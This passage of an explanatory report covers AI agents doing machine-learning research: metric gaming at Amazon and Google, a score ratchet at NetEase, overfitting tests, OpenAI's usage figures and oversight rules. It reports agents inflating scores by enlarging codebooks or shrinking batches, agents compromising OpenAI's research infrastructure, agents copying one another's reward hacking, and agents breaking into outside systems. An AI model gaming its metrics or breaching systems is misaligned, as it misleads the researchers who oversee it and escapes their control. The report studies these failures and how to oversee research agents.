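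The agent found that it could raise this score by enlarging the codebook, the set of codes available at each level. More codes make smaller groups, and the books in a small group tend to be more alike. For example, suppose two Italian cookbooks have a similarity of 0.9, two French ones have the same similarity, and any Italian book has a similarity of 0.5 to any French one. In a single group of four, the six pairs average 0.63. Splitting the group by cuisine raises the average to 0.9, although the model has learned nothing new about the books.

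That split would suit a customer, but further splits keep improving the score. With 100 codes per level, three levels allow a million groups, so 10 million books would average ten to a group. With 500 codes per level, three levels allow 125 million groups, and most books could end up in a group of their own. At Amazon, many of the narrowest groups shrank to a single book, which made them useless for browsing.

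People responded by limiting the number of levels and adding measures of whether the groups were usable and how well each group kept to one genre. They also explained in the agent's instructions why each measure mattered, and inspected the results between runs. In more than 150 experiments, no version met the targets for coherence, genre and group size at the same time. Chandran and colleagues concluded that the targets conflicted and that more tuning would not help. A person then designed a fixed procedure to adjust the groups after the model produced them.

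The best coherence score was 0.735, 2.1 times the hand-tuned score. Some of that gain may come from smaller groups rather than a better model, because the team kept the larger codebooks from its early experiments. The team also locked the evaluator so that the agent could not edit it, and lists this as a protection against gaming the metric. The agent could still exploit a badly chosen formula.

### An easier test at Google

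Google's agents exploited a metric in a different way. *RecEvolve* (Pan, Rungta and colleagues, 2026) used agents to improve a large recommender already in service. The recommender has one network that turns a user into a list of numbers and another that does the same for an item. During training, the model has to match each user in a batch with the right item, and the other users' items serve as wrong answers.

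In one session, the agents cut the batch from about 8,000 examples to about 1,000, which raised the scores without improving the recommendations. The scores rose because each user had an eighth as many wrong items to confuse with the right one. Random guessing would put the right item among the first 50 about 5% of the time with 1,000 items, compared with 0.6% with 8,000. People noticed the problem and restored the earlier version.

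Short trials also misled the agents. When Pan and colleagues limited the number of training steps, the agents consistently chose extreme learning rates, as high as 3.0, to gain as much as possible within that limit.

The main search gave more convincing results. In about two days, the agents completed 41 experiments and raised the main ranking score by 20%. Google then tested the winning model on live users and reported a 3.77% rise in user satisfaction, though without a margin of error. A live test helps guard against tricks like the smaller batch, because user satisfaction doesn't depend on how many wrong answers were used in training. After finding the winning design, the agents tried only small adjustments, which failed one after another. Pan and colleagues suspect that a real change of direction would have needed a person.

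### How a lucky result distorts later ones

Luck can mislead an agent even when the metric is sound. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes agents that improve recommendations in DASHEN, a gaming-community app from the Chinese company NetEase. The system kept a change if it raised the score by more than a set threshold in a single run, and the new version became the baseline for later changes. Its designers had written a correction for random variation between runs but had not switched it on.

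Suppose the current version has a true score of 0.7000, and a useless change scores 0.7015 by luck. AutoLR keeps the change and records 0.7015 as the score to beat. If a later change raises the true score to 0.7010, it looks like a loss and AutoLR rejects it. The useless code stays in every later version. Zhang and colleagues call this the "KEEP ratchet". The recorded score can only rise, so it looks like steady progress whether or not the model is improving.

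The size of the problem depends on how much scores vary by chance. Zhang and colleagues analysed the records with a threshold of 0.001. If repeated runs of the same code had a standard deviation of 0.0005, a useless change would have a 2.3% chance of passing against an accurate earlier score. Among 100 useless changes, the chance that at least one passes would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.023)^{100} \approx 0.90$$

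If a change had to pass in two independent runs, its chance of passing by luck would fall from 2.3% to about 0.05%. NetEase's system kept about 70 of the 1,586 changes it tested. Nobody had measured the variation between runs, so it is impossible to tell from the records how many of the 70 passed by luck. Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating a promising experiment before keeping the change, but they have not tested this.

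People limited the damage by controlling what reached users. Engineers chose which versions to test on live traffic, and a separate review determined which were fully released. All nine published reviews report gains, and in eight of them the time users spent on content rose by 1.0% to 1.7%. Some versions therefore seem to have helped, but these figures are weak evidence of how much of the recorded progress was real, because engineers had picked the versions and the records don't fully link them to the original experiments.

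### Strategies that fit in 32 tokens

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) found little sign that agents in ordinary use badly overfit a validation set, even after running hundreds of experiments against it. They suggest this is because successful strategies are simple to describe. A researcher may look at hundreds of scores, but the final recipe is often a short list of familiar choices, such as a type of network, an optimiser and a batch size. Such a list is too short to encode the details of thousands of validation examples.

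They tested this idea with agents because, unlike a human researcher, an agent can start again with no memory of earlier work:

1. An "explorer" agent improves a model, using its scores on the validation set.
2. Another agent summarises the explorer's strategy in at most 32 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
3. A fresh agent receives this message and the training data, but no validation data and none of the explorer's code. It builds a model from them.
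4. The researchers compare the two models' scores.

Bertran and colleagues did this on eight datasets, including photographs, census records and text. They compared the models at the 41 points where an explorer had set a new best score. At 38 of them, the fresh agent's model came within 5% of the explorer's or beat it. With an empty message, the fresh agent only equalled the explorer's first attempt, so the message carried useful information. In one test on language modelling, a 16-token message was enough, but performance fell sharply at 8 tokens, when the message lost details such as the batch size.

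The short message also allows a mathematical guarantee. For a model chosen before anyone looks at the n validation examples, with a loss between 0 and 1 on each, the chance that its validation loss differs from its true loss by more than ε is at most

$$2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

A message of at most B tokens from a vocabulary of V tokens can take at most V^(B+1) forms. With the training data and random seed fixed, each form leads to one model. The chance that any of these models has a gap larger than ε is therefore at most V^(B+1) times the chance for one. Setting the result equal to δ and solving for ε gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

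$$\big|\hat{R}_{\text{val}}(h_m) - R(h_m)\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{(B+1)\ln V + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here h_m is the model built from message m. The first R, with the hat, is its average loss on the validation set, and the second is its average loss on new data of the same kind. A longer message weakens the guarantee because it could carry more information about the validation examples, while a larger validation set strengthens it.

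The guarantee is loose in practice. For 32 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and 95% confidence, the gap could still be as large as 6.2 percentage points with 50,000 validation examples and 19.6 points with 5,000. The guarantee also covers only the fresh agent's model. If the explorer's model scores about the same, that suggests its strategy was simple too, but does not prove that its score is accurate.

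In another experiment, Bertran and colleagues told the explorer only whether each new model had beaten the best so far. With 50 attempts, there are about 14 million possible ways to reach a seventh improvement, far fewer than the 10¹⁶⁵ possible messages in the example above. For 5,000 validation examples, this tightens the guarantee to 4.7 points, and the guarantee covers the explorer's own model. On all eight datasets, the explorers did at least as well with these yes-or-no answers as with full scores, so hiding the exact scores may be a precaution that doesn't worsen results.

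These results are compatible with NetEase's problem. Bertran and colleagues think their agents were often choosing between strategies that performed very differently. AutoLR could keep a gain of 0.001, which is too small to confirm under either guarantee.

The agents did overfit when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means. Some agents trained their models on those examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on fresh data. New agents working from 128-token messages could not reproduce these gains. Treating a failure to reproduce as a sign of overfitting caught all 38 overfitted checkpoints and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64.

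This test can detect a model that has memorised the validation set, but not a bad metric. The R in the bound is the same loss measured on more data, so a metric that rewards the wrong thing will reward it there too. Instructions such as "use a larger codebook" and "cut the batch to 1,000" fit easily in 32 tokens, and a fresh agent that followed either one would probably get the same inflated score as the original agent.

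### OpenAI's measurements of its own research

In September and November 2026, OpenAI published figures on its researchers' use of agents. The September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates that by mid-August the research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Researchers mostly used agents to write code, give technical help and monitor runs, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

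OpenAI wrote in September that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. It also announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

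The November figures count only tasks that agents completed without help. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Success also varied widely by type of work, with estimated rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

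Researchers' choice of tasks may explain part of the rise. Suppose an agent succeeds at 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If easy tasks grow from 30% to 70% of what researchers delegate, the success rate rises from 25% to 45%, even though the agent is no better. OpenAI's mix of tasks did change over the period, so some of the improvement may come from people learning what to delegate. The outcomes are also estimates. In the September report, another agent judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the uncertain cases.

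Other figures measure activity more than progress, since heavy use can mean useful work or expensive dead ends. Each day in October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher, and the median researcher's use would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, though, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's staff for three months of access to the best agents, which suggests that researchers find them valuable.

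Researchers interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' judgement and complained of low-quality output. They said the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that "humans are still central to AI development".

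### A test of research judgement

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested judgement more directly in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). The group gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

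In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and were poor at picking out the most important findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people, so if a laboratory let them decide which results to pursue, they might choose the wrong ones. Epoch's standard is demanding, however, and two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

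### The evaluator, the changes and the release

Oversight of research agents depends partly on who controls the evaluator. At Amazon and NetEase, ordinary programs that the agents could not edit calculated the scores. Such programs have to be secure against agents that can write and run code. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it used to run training environments. It then restored the service with much tighter restrictions. Agents can also learn to cheat from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Sumer Vaid, 2026) found that agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate succeed by cheating.

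People also need time to read what the agents change. At OpenAI's October rate, a researcher who spent an hour a day on review would have about 46 hours of agent work to cover. Other agents can do some of the checking. In its first use, Amazon's Code Fixer corrected 14 bugs in one script, including one that would have left seven of eight GPUs idle for more than ten hours. But Code Fixer was checking whether the code would run properly, and code that does can still improve the wrong score.

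A company can instead require approval at a few important points. *Auto-RecSys* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta with two modes. In the interactive mode, the system stops for a person to choose the idea, review the code, approve the training run and review the results, while in the autonomous mode it skips all four stops. Li and colleagues expect autonomous operation to become safer as the system builds up a "playbook" for each model, which records working commands, hardware settings and past errors. A good playbook should prevent many failed runs, but it is less likely to reveal that a successful run has exploited the metric, so skipping the review of results may remain risky even as the playbook improves.

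Companies have been slowest to hand release decisions to agents. NetEase's engineers and reviewers kept those decisions, and OpenAI reports that people there did too. In an example from Anthropic, its model Claude found and repaired the fault in a broken data pipeline, tested the repair, and then asked an engineer whether to put it into use. The engineer's approval is most useful if someone has checked more than the agent's own summary.

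### Company rules and the EU AI Act

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In August, it placed further restrictions on its Astra model after preliminary evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. The following week, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59% in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, and other models took up about 85% of what this freed. Restricting one model can therefore protect against that model's risks without slowing research much overall. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

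Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated research. According to Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI's contribution is a plausible cause. The company has said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

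METR found that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before on clearly defined tasks (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which is close to the threshold of two. It judged that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration. The true figure could be below or above two, and progress on such tasks may not match progress in research with less clear goals. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure, which will make such a threshold harder to apply.

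Anthropic is also trying a simpler rule, which is to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the experiment in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The wait gives people some time to study a model before it helps to build the next one.

Since 2 August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models, which include large language models, to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. The developer of such a model must also evaluate it, assess and reduce serious risks, protect it with adequate cybersecurity and report serious incidents. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the rules began.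 OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's practices for models that the Act covers.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (*The EU can now inspect AI models*, The Next Web, 2026). None of these duties requires a person to approve individual experiments. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that some lawyers think this exemption covers even the tests in which the two companies' agents broke into outside systems.
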